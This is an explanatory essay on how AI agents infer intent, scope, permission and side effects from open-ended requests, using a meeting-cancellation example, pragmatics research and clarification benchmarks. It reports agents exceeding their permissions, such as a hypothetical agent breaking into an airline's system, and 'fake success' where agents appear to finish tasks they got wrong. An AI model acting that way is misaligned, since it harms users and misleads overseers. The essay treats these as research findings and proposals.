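# How AI agents infer intent, permissions and side effects from natural-language instructions

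## What a button settles and an open-ended request leaves open

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools in a loop. It can read files, search a calendar, send messages or run commands, and it chooses each step based on the last result. People mostly direct agents with open-ended requests in ordinary language, such as "fix the failing tests", which state a goal and leave the steps to the agent. Older software works from explicit commands, which specify both the action and its object before anything runs. Examples include pressing Delete on a selected photo and typing the exact name of a file to erase.

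Open-ended requests are convenient, but many are underspecified, meaning that they fit several courses of action even in context. The agent has to work out what the user meant, how much she asked it to do, what she has allowed and what else its actions may change. An agent that misreads a request may delete something or write to twenty people before the user can correct it, whereas a chatbot that misreads a question gives a poor answer and the user can ask again.

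This situation is now common. On 24 November 2026, Google gave its calendar users general access to a service that lets AI agents search and manage events, respond to invitations and suggest meeting times. A user can type "Cancel my meeting with Sam tomorrow and let everyone know", and an agent can do both.

### The loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle as it runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

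1. Software around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model takes in the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as "list the files in this folder".
3. If the model requested a tool call, the software runs it and adds the output to the prompt.
4. The model takes in the longer prompt and again produces a message or a tool call. The cycle ends when it produces a message.

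That closing message usually answers the request, but it can also be a question to the user, so the loop has a natural place for the agent to ask one.

The software in steps 1 and 3 is the harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to the company's coding agent, uses the term for the layer that provides the tools and manages what the model sees. The model can only produce text. Google's *MCP Reference* defines a tool as a function that a language model can use "to perform an action in the real world" (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to outside services). The harness carries out the action described in the text of a tool call, and it may ask the user for approval first.

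One request can set off a long chain of actions the user never named. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to "fix the failing tests", and Claude might run the tests, read the errors, find, read and edit the relevant source files, and run the tests again. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user. The main output is often the changed files on the user's machine, which the closing message only describes.

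The user's sentence is also a small part of the model's input. Codex precedes it with a description of the sandbox (the limits on file and network access for Codex's own commands), instructions on when to ask for permission, the folders it may write to and its working directory. Each item has a role, and system and developer messages outrank the user's. The same words can therefore lead to different actions under a different harness. Codex's sandbox does not cover tools from outside services, such as a calendar, so they have to enforce their own limits.

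A model can take in only so much text at once, so both Codex and Claude Code replace a long conversation with a summary when it nears the limit. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost. If a user wrote "don't email any clients" at nine in the morning, that instruction might no longer be in the text the model receives at noon.

### Cancelling the meeting by hand

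Suppose a user meets Sam and five colleagues every Wednesday, and tomorrow is Wednesday. She opens tomorrow's page in Google Calendar and clicks the event. The click fixes the referent, the particular event she means, so nobody has to interpret a phrase like "my meeting with Sam".

She then clicks Delete. Google's *Delete an event* lists three choices for a repeating event: "This event", "This and following events" and "All events". Her choice sets the scope, or how much the request covers. GRCC's *Retracting/Deleting an Event in Google Calendar* (2019), a college help desk guide, describes a further prompt for events with guests. It offers to notify them, with Send and Don't Send buttons and space for a message. For someone who only wants the hour free, those emails are a side effect, a change that comes with the action but isn't part of the requested result. This user wants the emails to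 go out, so she clicks Send.

The same clicks also grant permission. When she presses Delete on this event, she authorises the program to delete it, but not Thursday's. The options also depend on her role. If someone else invited her, she doesn't see the options for the series, and if she removes the event, Calendar tells the organiser that she has declined. Whether "cancel" can mean calling off the meeting or only not attending therefore depends on who created it, which the program checks before she presses anything.

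Pressing a button can have effects that the user doesn't choose separately. When a user deletes a Google Calendar event she created, it also disappears from her guests' calendars. She can restore it from the trash for 30 days, but the guests have to reply to the invitation again, and someone else may have booked the room by then. If she chooses "This and following events", those events skip the trash and she can't recover them. Google's designers decided these effects in advance, but a user who hasn't read the help page may learn of them only after deleting the event.

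### The same task in one sentence

Now she types the sentence to an agent. Google's *Events* specifies that a program deleting an event through Google's programming interface must supply a calendar identifier and an event identifier. The program can also specify whether notices go to all guests, only those who use a calendar other than Google's, or none. Her sentence contains none of these values, so the agent must derive them, which requires settling five things.

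- The referent. Tomorrow's calendar may hold two meetings with a Sam, or the only match may be a company-wide session that Sam also happens to attend. "Everyone" needs a referent as well. It could mean the guests, or only those who accepted, or also the assistant who ordered lunch.
- The scope. She may mean one Wednesday or the end of the whole series. "Tomorrow" points to the single date, but the tool may not start from there.
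- The permission. She asked for a cancellation, so presumably she allows one. She has not said whether the agent may write to clients outside the company in her name, or delete a meeting that a colleague organised with her.
- The side effects. Cancelling may give up a room that was hard to get, and restoring the event later will not restore the guests' replies.
- Its own confidence. The agent has to judge whether it is sure enough of the other four to go ahead, or should first put a clarifying question to her.

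The calendar program has no equivalent of the last item, because it never has to estimate the probability that she meant the event she clicked.

When a request leaves a detail open, the tool's default often settles it, and defaults differ between tools. Macro's *DeleteCalendarEvent* describes a deletion tool for agents that, for repeating events, defaults to "all", the entire series. The tool notifies guests immediately. Under the tool's description, the agent must confirm with the user first because the deletion cannot be undone. An agent that found the right meeting but omitted the setting for repeating events would delete every Wednesday meeting with Sam. Defaults for notifying guests also differ. An older setting in Google's programming interface leaves notifications off by default, while Google's event-editing tool for agents emails guests unless the agent chooses otherwise, according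 to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*.

Even the verb "cancel" can mean more than one action. The preview version of Google's *MCP Reference* assigns requests to cancel a meeting to the tool that responds to invitations, and requests to delete an event to the deletion tool. An agent that followed this guidance would decline the meeting with Sam, which is sensible if Sam organised it. But if the user organised it, five colleagues may still turn up.

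Google has also published ready-made instructions for nearly the same task, called *recipe-cancel-and-notify*. The three steps are to find the meeting in the agenda and note its identifier, delete it with notices to all guests, and then email the attendees that the meeting is off. None of the steps checks whether the meeting repeats. The deletion already sends an email to every attendee, so the third step sends them a second one. The extra email is probably harmless when the user has asked to "let everyone know". But whoever wrote the recipe chose the side effects for all users, much as the designer of a button does, and the user doesn't see the choice.

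### Why the button works

A Delete button does the same thing every time because a designer decided in advance what it does. It belongs to a wider style of interface called direct manipulation, a term Ben Shneiderman coined in 1982. In his debate with Pattie Maes, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), he lists its features: rapid, incremental and reversible actions, selection by pointing, and feedback within a tenth of a second. Users can point at an object instead of describing it. Small steps with instant feedback expose a wrong selection while it is still easy to correct, and reversibility lets users undo some of the mistakes they didn't catch in time.

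Visible objects on a screen also help a user and a program understand each other. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) uses the term common ground, which in research on human conversation means the knowledge and assumptions that two speakers share and know they share. The user has to tell the agent what to achieve and which preferences to respect, and the agent has to tell the user what it is about to do and, afterwards, what side effects there were. The aim is for the user to catch a misunderstanding before the agent does something irrevocable. In a calendar program, much of this common ground already exists, because the user can see the same coloured rectangle that the program will change. An agent that starts from a sentence has to establish common ground in words or guess what the user means.

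A click can also grant access. In *User-Driven Access Control*, Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012) addressed a problem with phones and browsers, which isolate each app and so need a way for the user to let an app reach her camera or photos. Android at the time showed the user a list of everything the app requested, called a manifest, at installation, and the app then kept its access permanently. iPhones showed a prompt the first time an app requested access to something. Roesner and colleagues object that people pay little attention to manifests and understand them poorly. Prompts seem pointless whenever the user does intend to grant access, which teaches her to ignore them.

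Their alternative grants permission through an action that the user was going to take anyway. An app embeds a button that belongs to the operating system, called an "access control gadget". When the user clicks the camera gadget, the click grants the app permission to take a picture. For one-time access, the app never controls the camera. The system takes the photo at that moment and gives it to the app, so the app cannot save its permission and use it later, when the camera is pointing at something else.

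The prototype's file picker shows the principle best. The user presses "Choose content", browses items from several other apps and picks one. Picking the item also authorises the requesting app to use it. The app receives nothing else, and the picker itself gets no access to the item.

All this depends on the click being genuine, and much of the engineering goes into ensuring that it is. The system keeps the gadget opaque and fully visible, activates it only after it has stayed in the same place for 200 milliseconds, and prevents apps from generating clicks. A malicious game could still trick users into clicking location gadgets by using them as the circles in tic-tac-toe.

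To test whether real apps could work under such a rule, Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android apps and found 143 cases in which an app accessed the user's data or device features. In 62% of them, the app needed access only briefly and in direct response to something the user did. They judged that only five of the 100 apps needed full permanent access. They also surveyed 139 users, the largest group of whom, over 40%, wrongly believed that apps could see the clipboard only when the user pasted. In a second survey of 186 people, most respondents thought that an app should not be able to use the camera or send a text before they had pressed the relevant button, though they were less concerned about location. More than four-fifths of that sample were men, so the percentages may not apply to users in general. Still, people seem to have assumed that clicking a button gave an app permission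 before any system worked that way.

An agent with a calendar connection is closer to the manifest. Google's reference for deleting an event lists four permissions, any of which lets a program do it, and each covers a whole class of events or calendars. The user grants one of them when she connects the agent. By the time she writes about Sam, the agent can already delete other meetings too, and her request doesn't narrow that ability. The agent can therefore do more than she has allowed, whereas a click on a gadget both allowed an action and made it possible.

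Words, like clicks, can be explicit commands if the system gives them one meaning beforehand. In the same prototype, the camera's software can register the phrase "Take a picture", and when the user says it, the app she is using is then permitted to take one. Text typed at a command line also has a fixed meaning and an immediate effect.

### The right command on the wrong machine

A command's fixed meaning does not protect a person who is mistaken about the situation. In January 2017, GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code, kept its database on one server, db1, and a live copy on another, db2. On the evening of the 31st, heavy load made the copy fall behind, and engineers had to rebuild it by emptying the data directory on db2 and copying everything across again. When the copying tool hung without a useful message, an engineer suspected that leftover files were in the way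 and tried to wipe the directory again, but ran the command on db1 by mistake. The engineer noticed and stopped the command after a second or two, but it had already deleted about 300 GB.

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) also describes how the backups failed. The daily backup program had been stopping with an error because it was the wrong version for the database, and the mail server had been rejecting the warnings. GitLab recovered from a snapshot an engineer had taken about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. The site was down for about 18 hours, and the company estimates it lost around 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

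This command settled all five points that the sentence about Sam leaves to the agent. It named the action and the directory, and the engineer who ran it was authorized to do so. But the engineer was mistaken about which server it would run on, and a command line cannot compare an instruction with its purpose. An agent asked to "rebuild the copy on the second server" would at least have had the information to make that comparison, since it could look up the name of the machine it was on. This does not mean that agents make such checks reliably.

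GitLab's remedies are close to what Shneiderman would have recommended. The company set out to show engineers more clearly which server they are using, and to make recovery quick and routine. It decided against blocking dangerous commands, reasoning that a safer delete command would guard against only one of many ways to lose data.

Graphical tools can fail in a similar way when users miss what is on the screen, and one such failure contributed to the same evening's trouble. Part of the load on the database came from a background job that was deleting a GitLab employee's account. A troll had reported the employee for abuse, and GitLab's system for handling reports made it too easy to overlook the details of the reported account.

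Exact commands have another limit that more care would not remove, which is that the user has to know the steps. Someone who asks an agent to fix failing tests usually does not know which file contains the fault, and finding it is much of the work. No menu can offer her the right edit in advance. Anthropic therefore advises users to treat Claude like a capable colleague, giving it context and direction and letting it find out which files to read and which commands to run. But this leaves some of her requirements unstated. Bansal and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that fixes a bug without realising that the fix must also work with older versions of the software, or that removes an unrelated function in the process. A programmer making the edits by hand might have avoided both mistakes.

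### Shneiderman against Maes

Shneiderman and Maes argued over this trade-off at two conferences in early 1997. Maes led the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Lab. Her agents were programs that learned a user's habits and then acted without being asked. One of them, Letizia, tracked what a person read on the web and searched the links ahead for pages they might like. Most of her agents did not use natural language, but the dispute still applies to today's agents because it was about whether people should delegate tasks to software whose steps they do not control.

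Shneiderman's best argument is that people feel in control when they can see their options and foresee what each action will do, and that people who are in control can answer for their decisions. He thought talk of intelligent, autonomous agents weakens this connection between control and responsibility, and he cited press articles that held the computer responsible for failures that, in his view, programmers or operators cause. He also had evidence from cockpits and nuclear plant control rooms, where operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it could have helped them.

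He also doubted that people could tell software in advance what to look for. His group had found a pattern that nobody would have thought to ask an agent for. When they plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders on one screen, they saw odd lines that looked like a bug. The lines were drug arrests from a single county, all made on one day, and the offenders had all gone onto treatment plans at the same time.

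Maes answered that she would not repair her car's engine even if she had a perfect interface for doing it, because she did not want to bother with fixing cars. Better design cannot meet this objection, since even a good interface takes the user's time and attention. She added that computers now connected people to a network that changed by itself, that most new users had no training, and that the number of things to keep track of kept growing. Overloaded people delegate to assistants and students, and she expected them to delegate to software for the same reason. They would give up control over the details but keep control over the result, as she did with her mechanic.

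Her most instructive example is Kasbah, a marketplace in which agents bought and sold second-hand goods for their owners. The owner of a U2 album could tell an agent to ask $12 for it, go no lower than $9, take up to two months and hold out on the price until near the end. The agent negotiated alone, but the owner had already set the item, the price limits, the deadline and the style of bargaining. A request like "Cancel my meeting with Sam tomorrow and let everyone know" leaves far more for the agent to decide.

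By the end, the two held fairly similar positions. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation, insisted that users must be able to bypass them, and agreed that people should take responsibility for the agents they use. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", welcoming adaptive software below the surface, as in a car engine that adjusts itself while the pedal stays predictable. He remained wary of the word "agent". During one of the debates, Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which a colleague was using to take pictures at the time, was a sort of agent. Almost all the pictures were unusable because the colleague didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame. Shneiderman blamed the colleague, himself for not explaining the camera, and perhaps the manufacturer. Assigning fault after an agent cancels the wrong meeting involves much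 the same division.

Horvitz responded to the debate by arguing for combining automated services with direct manipulation, using a meeting-scheduling program as the example. Shneiderman counted natural language among the failures, citing commercial products that had vanished, and Maes thought speech too ambiguous for most purposes, but plain-language requests are now the normal way to instruct an agent. Maes had also limited herself to tasks where a mistake, such as suggesting a web page the user doesn't care for, would do little harm, because she believed it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing.

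Today's agents can take actions that cannot always be easily undone. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it so that the user can restore it, but Anthropic says the tool cannot do the same for actions on remote systems such as databases. In the example of the meeting with Sam, a small difference in what the agent deletes can make recovery much harder. If the agent deletes the wrong Wednesday, the user can restore it from the trash and ask the guests to reply again, but if it deletes "this and following", she has to rebuild the series by hand.

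## How an agent forms a reading of a request

The request "Cancel my meeting with Sam tomorrow and let everyone know" leaves out most of the values that the calendar tool needs. To supply them, the agent needs a reading of the request, which is a working interpretation of what the user wants. People routinely form such readings without noticing, and linguists and psychologists have described the process in enough detail to write it as a calculation. Language models do not carry out that calculation, but it provides a standard for judging their readings.

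### What the agent has to go on

The user's own words come first, and even small ones can matter. "Everyone", for example, suggests a meeting with several guests. Earlier turns of the conversation may narrow the possible meanings. If the user mentioned an hour ago that the budget review with Sam clashes with a dentist's appointment, the budget review is probably the meeting she wants to cancel. The developer may have added instructions, perhaps to write to guests in a formal tone. Coding agents also read project files, which may contain instructions for running the tests or list folders to leave alone. Some agents keep a memory of earlier sessions, which could include a note that the user always calls her client "Samantha".

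All of this can be in the prompt from the start. The agent has to look up the rest, for example by opening tomorrow's calendar and checking who organised each event.

Inspecting the environment also reveals gaps that are hard to see from the request alone. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) altered programming and database tasks so that essential information was missing, ambiguous or contradictory, and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated colleague about it. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, and 11% when it had only the task description. One task involves counting "quick pit stops", and an agent may not notice that "quick" is undefined until it looks for the definition. Similarly, "my meeting with Sam" can seem clear until the agent opens the calendar and finds more than one.

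### What a cooperative speaker would have said

The study of how people get from a speaker's words to what she means by them in a particular situation is called pragmatics. Its best-known idea comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed in 1975 that listeners assume the speaker is trying to cooperate. He divided cooperation into four maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the listener needs, and no more.
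- Quality: say only what you believe and have grounds for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Because listeners expect speakers to follow the maxims, they can draw conclusions from a speaker's wording and from what she leaves out. A user who writes only "Sam" presumably thinks "Sam" is enough. If she meant someone she rarely mentions, she would have added a surname or a company. By the maxim of relation, "everyone" in "let everyone know" means the people affected by this cancellation, not the whole company. If she had written "see to it that my meeting with Sam doesn't happen", the odd wording would make a listener wonder whether she wanted something other than an ordinary cancellation.

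People make these inferences reliably. In an experiment in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives* (2026), participants read remarks in which the speaker broke a conversational maxim by saying too little, too much, something irrelevant or something oddly worded. They picked the implied meaning from four options far more often than the 25% expected from guessing, though they did somewhat worse when the speaker said too much.

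A listener's interpretation of a message depends on what else the speaker could have said. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) gives an example from a reference game, in which a listener works out which object a speaker means. An ambiguous message could refer to a square or a triangle, and the speaker had the word "triangle" available but not "square". The listener reasons that someone who meant the triangle could have said so, and therefore picks the square. The interpretation also depends on who is speaking. When Mayn and colleagues told adults that such a message came from a four-year-old, the adults seemed to expect less of this reasoning from the child than from another adult, although individuals varied a lot.

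### The inference as a calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts the same reasoning into numbers:

P(intent | words, context) ∝ P(words | intent, context) × P(intent | context)

The last term, the prior, is how likely each intent was before the user wrote anything. The term before it, the likelihood, is the chance that she would have chosen these words if she had that intent. Multiplying the two for each possible intent, then scaling the results to add up to 1, gives the posterior, the probability of each intent given what she wrote.

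Suppose the user has meetings tomorrow with two people called Sam, a colleague and a client. The agent uses her habits to set a prior probability of 0.7 that she means the colleague's meeting and 0.3 that she means the client's. She nearly always calls the colleague just "Sam" but usually adds the company name when she means the client, so the probability that she says only "Sam" is 0.8 if she means the colleague and 0.2 if she means the client.

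| | Colleague's meeting | Client's meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Chance of saying just "Sam" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Posterior (product divided by 0.62) | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Her choice of words has raised the probability that she means the colleague's meeting from 0.7 to about 0.90. Context could lower it again. If the agent finds an email from this morning in which the client asks to postpone, the prior might change to 0.3 for the colleague's meeting and 0.7 for the client's. With that prior, the same words give the colleague's meeting a probability of only 0.63. Whether 0.90 is high enough to act on depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

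The likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2 came from her habits, and an agent that has just met her would have no such record. The rational speech acts model, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012, derives them from the assumption that speakers choose their words sensibly. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) sets it out in three steps, which look like this if all phrases are equally easy to say:

1. A literal listener rules out only the intents that the words cannot describe, and otherwise keeps the prior.
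2. A speaker chooses words according to how well they would lead the literal listener to her intent: S(words | intent) ∝ L(intent | words)^α. A higher α means a speaker who picks the best wording more consistently.
3. A pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to that speaker.

In the earlier example of the two Sams, with the original prior and α = 1, suppose the speaker can say "my meeting with Sam" or "my client meeting with Sam". The first phrase fits both meetings, so a literal listener who hears it still gives the colleague's meeting a probability of 0.7 and the client's 0.3. The second fits only the client's. If the speaker means the client's meeting, the literal listener will pick the right one with probability 0.3 after the short phrase and 1 after the long one, so she uses the short phrase 0.3/1.3 of the time, or about 23%. If she means the colleague's meeting, she can use only the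 short phrase. A pragmatic listener who hears the short phrase therefore compares 0.7 × 1 with 0.3 × 0.23, which gives the colleague's meeting a probability of 0.91. With α = 2, it would be 0.97.

That comes close to the earlier result without using any record of how often she says just "Sam". But somebody still has to supply the prior and the list of phrases she might have used. Making that list was a serious obstacle in open-ended conversation, where the possible phrases are endless. *On the Same Wavelength?* uses a language model to generate the phrases.

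### How closely language models match it

A language model produces text one piece at a time from the prompt, and no step in the agent's loop lists the two meetings, assigns them priors and multiplies. The model can still reach similar answers because it learned from a vast amount of writing by people who make these inferences.

Models' readings of single remarks match people's well. *On the Same Wavelength?* is named after a party game in which one player gives a clue to a hidden number on a scale between two opposites. For 70 on a scale from hot to cold, the clue was "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76. The largest models it tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came close to human accuracy, and the best model in each family gave average guesses that typically correlated above 0.9 with people's. But the models' guesses tended to concentrate in a narrower range than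 people's, which suggests overconfidence. An agent with the same tendency might correctly choose the colleague's meeting but give the client's far less than a 10% chance.

Models also fill gaps the way a cooperative speaker would expect. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had three leading 2025 models build block structures from instructions that sometimes left out a colour or a number. One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, omitted a detail only when it was the same as in the structure just built. Without being given any examples, GPT-5.1 made the expected inference from her instructions 98% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89%.

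A second speaker, Literal Lisa, omitted the same kinds of detail, but the obvious inference was wrong in 8 of 12 cases. A Bayesian listener would learn to trust her omissions less. When the models rated their confidence on a four-point scale, GPT's ratings for her incomplete instructions were 0.6 points lower than for Pia's, Gemini's 0.28 lower and Claude's 0.1 lower. Bila and colleagues also let the models give up 5 points to ask a question, with 10 points to win or lose on each structure. GPT asked either speaker almost nothing. Gemini asked Pia about 12 questions and Lisa 12, while Claude asked Pia 8.5 and Lisa 9.5. Human participants who asked anything did so in 37% of Lisa's trials and 28% of Pia's, even though nobody answered them. So two of the models rated their confidence differently for the two speakers, but that made little difference to when they asked for help. *How Hypocritical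 Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) found a related gap. Many models were considerably better at judging whether a remark suited its context than at producing suitable remarks.

Models did worst when they had to learn about one user over time. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend one of three flights in each of five rounds, then told them which flight the simulated user preferred. There were only 624 possible sets of preferences, so a program could apply Bayes' rule exactly. The program's accuracy on new flights rose from 58% after the first round to 81% after the fifth. GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45% to 51%, where guessing would give 33%. People also did poorly, going from 39% to 47%. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models not trained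 for the task often fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

These models are old, and current ones may well do better. Training also helps. Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, to imitate the Bayesian program's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and its final accuracy rose from 37% to 76%. Training on the user's true choices raised it only to 61%. The program's early mistakes were presumably useful because they showed what a sensible guess looks like when there is little evidence.

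Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, then read approximate beliefs about the user's preferences from the trained model's middle layers. The untrained model had no such readable beliefs. When the researchers inserted different beliefs into the trained model, its recommendations partly changed to match. So even a model trained to behave like Bayes' rule only partly follows it internally.

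An agent can also use the language model only to supply the inputs and have ordinary software do the calculation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model proposes several readings of the user's intent and scores how well each fits the conversation, and a program uses the scores as weights. The method avoids using the model's own word probabilities, which can shift with typos or the length of the text. It was tested on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. An agent using this method with an older Llama model satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for one fine-tuned to ask questions. The method also chooses when to ask, so the explicit beliefs don't account for all of the improvement. The users were all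 simulated, and real people may be less predictable.

### Why people need so few words

In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, and Barath Raghavan argue that users cannot solve the problem by writing better instructions. They borrow a joke from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told there is, "in the cells of the eggplant". No list of exceptions could exclude every such answer. If someone asks a friend for coffee, the friend pours a cup or buys one, and doesn't bring raw beans or take a stranger's cup. The friend rules these out through general knowledge, a shared culture and everything the two have said to each other before, rather than through the wording of the request. Schneier and Raghavan add that misunderstandings become more likely the less two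 people have in common.

In terms of the formula, shared background gives the speaker and the listener similar priors. The user shortens her message to what someone with her own priors would need. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) makes the corresponding point that listeners with different priors can interpret the same ambiguous message differently. A colleague who hears "my meeting with Sam" may have learned over lunch that the client call moved to Friday. The agent starts from what is typical in its training text and adds whatever is in the prompt. If nobody wrote the change down, the agent's prior is wrong, and even perfect Bayesian reasoning would make it confident about the wrong meeting.

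People also build shared background as they talk. Once two people settle on a name for something, they shorten it and keep using it. Studies reviewed in *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) found that models that handle both images and text often fail to do this over repeated turns. An agent might similarly miss that a user has been calling the budget review "the Sam thing" since Monday.

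Schneier and Raghavan want to measure how far an agent's behaviour departs from what the user meant. They describe two kinds of failure as genies. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted King Midas his golden touch, follows the words of a request in a way that nobody wanted, such as changing the user's phone number when asked to stop spam calls. A "golem" genie gets the right result but causes harm along the way, for instance by breaking into an airline's system to book a seat on a full flight. They exclude ordinary errors, such as fetching the second quarter's figures instead of the third's, and cases in which an outsider tricks the agent. In a companion piece, *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026), Schneier notes that filters for bad instructions don't prevent these failures, because the instructions were fine.

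The test tasks would contain tempting misreadings or shortcuts that a reasonable person would reject, and some could not be done honestly at all. Another design gives the same request in several contexts that call for different actions. Human judges would decide whether the agent did what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. The scoring would:

- rate the two kinds of failure separately and together, going by the agent's worst behaviour;
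- weight each failure by the harm it would cause;
- run the same model in several harnesses, to find out which limits keep it in check;
- also count whether the work got done, so that an agent cannot get a perfect score by stalling or asking endless questions.

This is a proposal, with no formula or results yet. It relies heavily on the reasonable person, a standard borrowed from the law. Judges would probably agree about the coffee, but they might well disagree about whether "everyone" includes someone who declined the invitation. The point about harnesses seems right, since an agent's prompt and tools do so much to shape its reading. Schneier and Raghavan also want to use the measure to assign blame. If a system violates the reasonable meaning of an instruction, they attribute the misbehaviour to the AI, not the user. Shneiderman would presumably want to hold the company responsible as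 well.

### Whether training rewards guessing

An agent may form a poor reading of a request and still not ask the user to clarify it. *Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024) describes "fake success", in which an agent seems to finish a vague task but misses what the user wanted. Its example is a request for the best yoga class "in my city" that doesn't name the city. Qian and colleagues trained a small model to question the user before handing the task on, because most models at the time rarely did so on their own initiative.

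One suspected reason that agents guess at ambiguous requests is the way developers score models. Suppose a training exercise awards 1 point if the agent deletes the right meeting and 0 otherwise. An agent that is 90% sure of its reading scores 0.9 on average by acting, and 0 if it stops to report that the request is ambiguous. Even if it is only 10% sure, it scores better by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make this argument about factual questions. They compare models to students taking an exam where a blank answer scores no better than a wrong one, and argue that changing how the main benchmarks are scored would do more good than adding new tests for false statements.

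The argument applies to agents only when nobody is there to answer their questions, or when asking loses more points than the answer gains. If a simulated user answers questions during training, the agent can find out which Sam she meant and earn nearly the full point, so a reward for finished tasks would favour asking over guessing. Trinh and colleagues point out that the usual coding benchmarks supply complete instructions and score only the result, so a lucky guess scores the same as a careful question.

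Models' behaviour fits this account. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) removed the key referent from 142 factual questions, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open models asked for clarification or declined in 34% of cases and answered the rest. Only 5.7% of those answers mentioned the missing context or stated which referent the model had assumed, and 52% were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions. But the study measured only behaviour, which could have causes unrelated to scoring.

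*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with ordinary versions from the same six families. The reasoning models were worse at declining questions that lacked necessary information, relative to how well they answered complete ones. They often identified the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning but carried on. This suggests that reasoning training may contribute to the problem, but such training changes several things at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-5.4-mini, which requested very few clarifications once its reasoning effort was set above "low".

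Changing the training reward changes how models handle incomplete requests. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues trained four small reasoning models with a reward that also penalised reasoning beyond the point where the model had worked out whether anything was missing. Their ability to abstain improved by 14.7% on average, and they answered about as well as before. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a mid-sized model for asking relevant questions that covered the missing information. It asked better questions and finished more tasks, including in a domain it had not trained on. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a small model was rewarded for asking useful questions that users could answer. It matched GPT-5 on software tasks while asking 41% fewer questions.

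In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present the strongest evidence against blaming the reward alone. They trained small agents on customer-service tasks, with simulated customers who could answer questions, and blanked out up to 40% of the sentences in the customers' replies. On the booking tasks, a prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made agents ask five times as often after a damaged reply, but barely changed their success rate. Ordinary training on task success raised that rate by 16.8 points in the same comparison. The agents' main problem was that they could not tell what was missing. They flagged as missing about half of the details they had already received, and telling them which details were missing did not get them to act on it. An extra reward for recovering lost information did not help either, because the agents earned it too rarely to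 learn from it.

Bao and colleagues got better results by keeping the reward for success but assigning credit turn by turn. The standard method gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a turn that asks for the missing date gets as much as one that repeats a failed search. In their version, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is missing and how it is filling the gap, and training compares turns from different attempts that reached the same situation. When replies were most heavily damaged, the smaller agent completed 76.8% of the booking tasks, compared with 72.0% under the standard method. Rewarding finished tasks therefore seems most likely to teach guessing when the agent has nobody to ask during training, though an agent that can ask still has to learn which of its questions helped.

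## What developers tell their models to assume

Training gives a model unwritten habits about when to guess and when to ask. Developers also publish documents describing the habits they want, and train their models to have them. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) call these documents model specifications in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*. They note that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish them, with little independent guidance on how to write one.

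The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec came out on 29 October 2026 and groups its guidance under five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models need to do more than interpret their specific instructions because they now take more consequential actions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the text with an earlier version and found the two similar in philosophy and practice.

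### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version of 27 October 2025, gives every instruction a level of authority. Higher levels override lower ones:

- Root: rules in the Spec that nobody can override, mostly prohibitions.
- System: rules set by OpenAI, which can vary with the product or the user's age.
- Developer: instructions from whoever built the application.
- User: the user's requests, plus defaults that change only if someone explicitly changes them.
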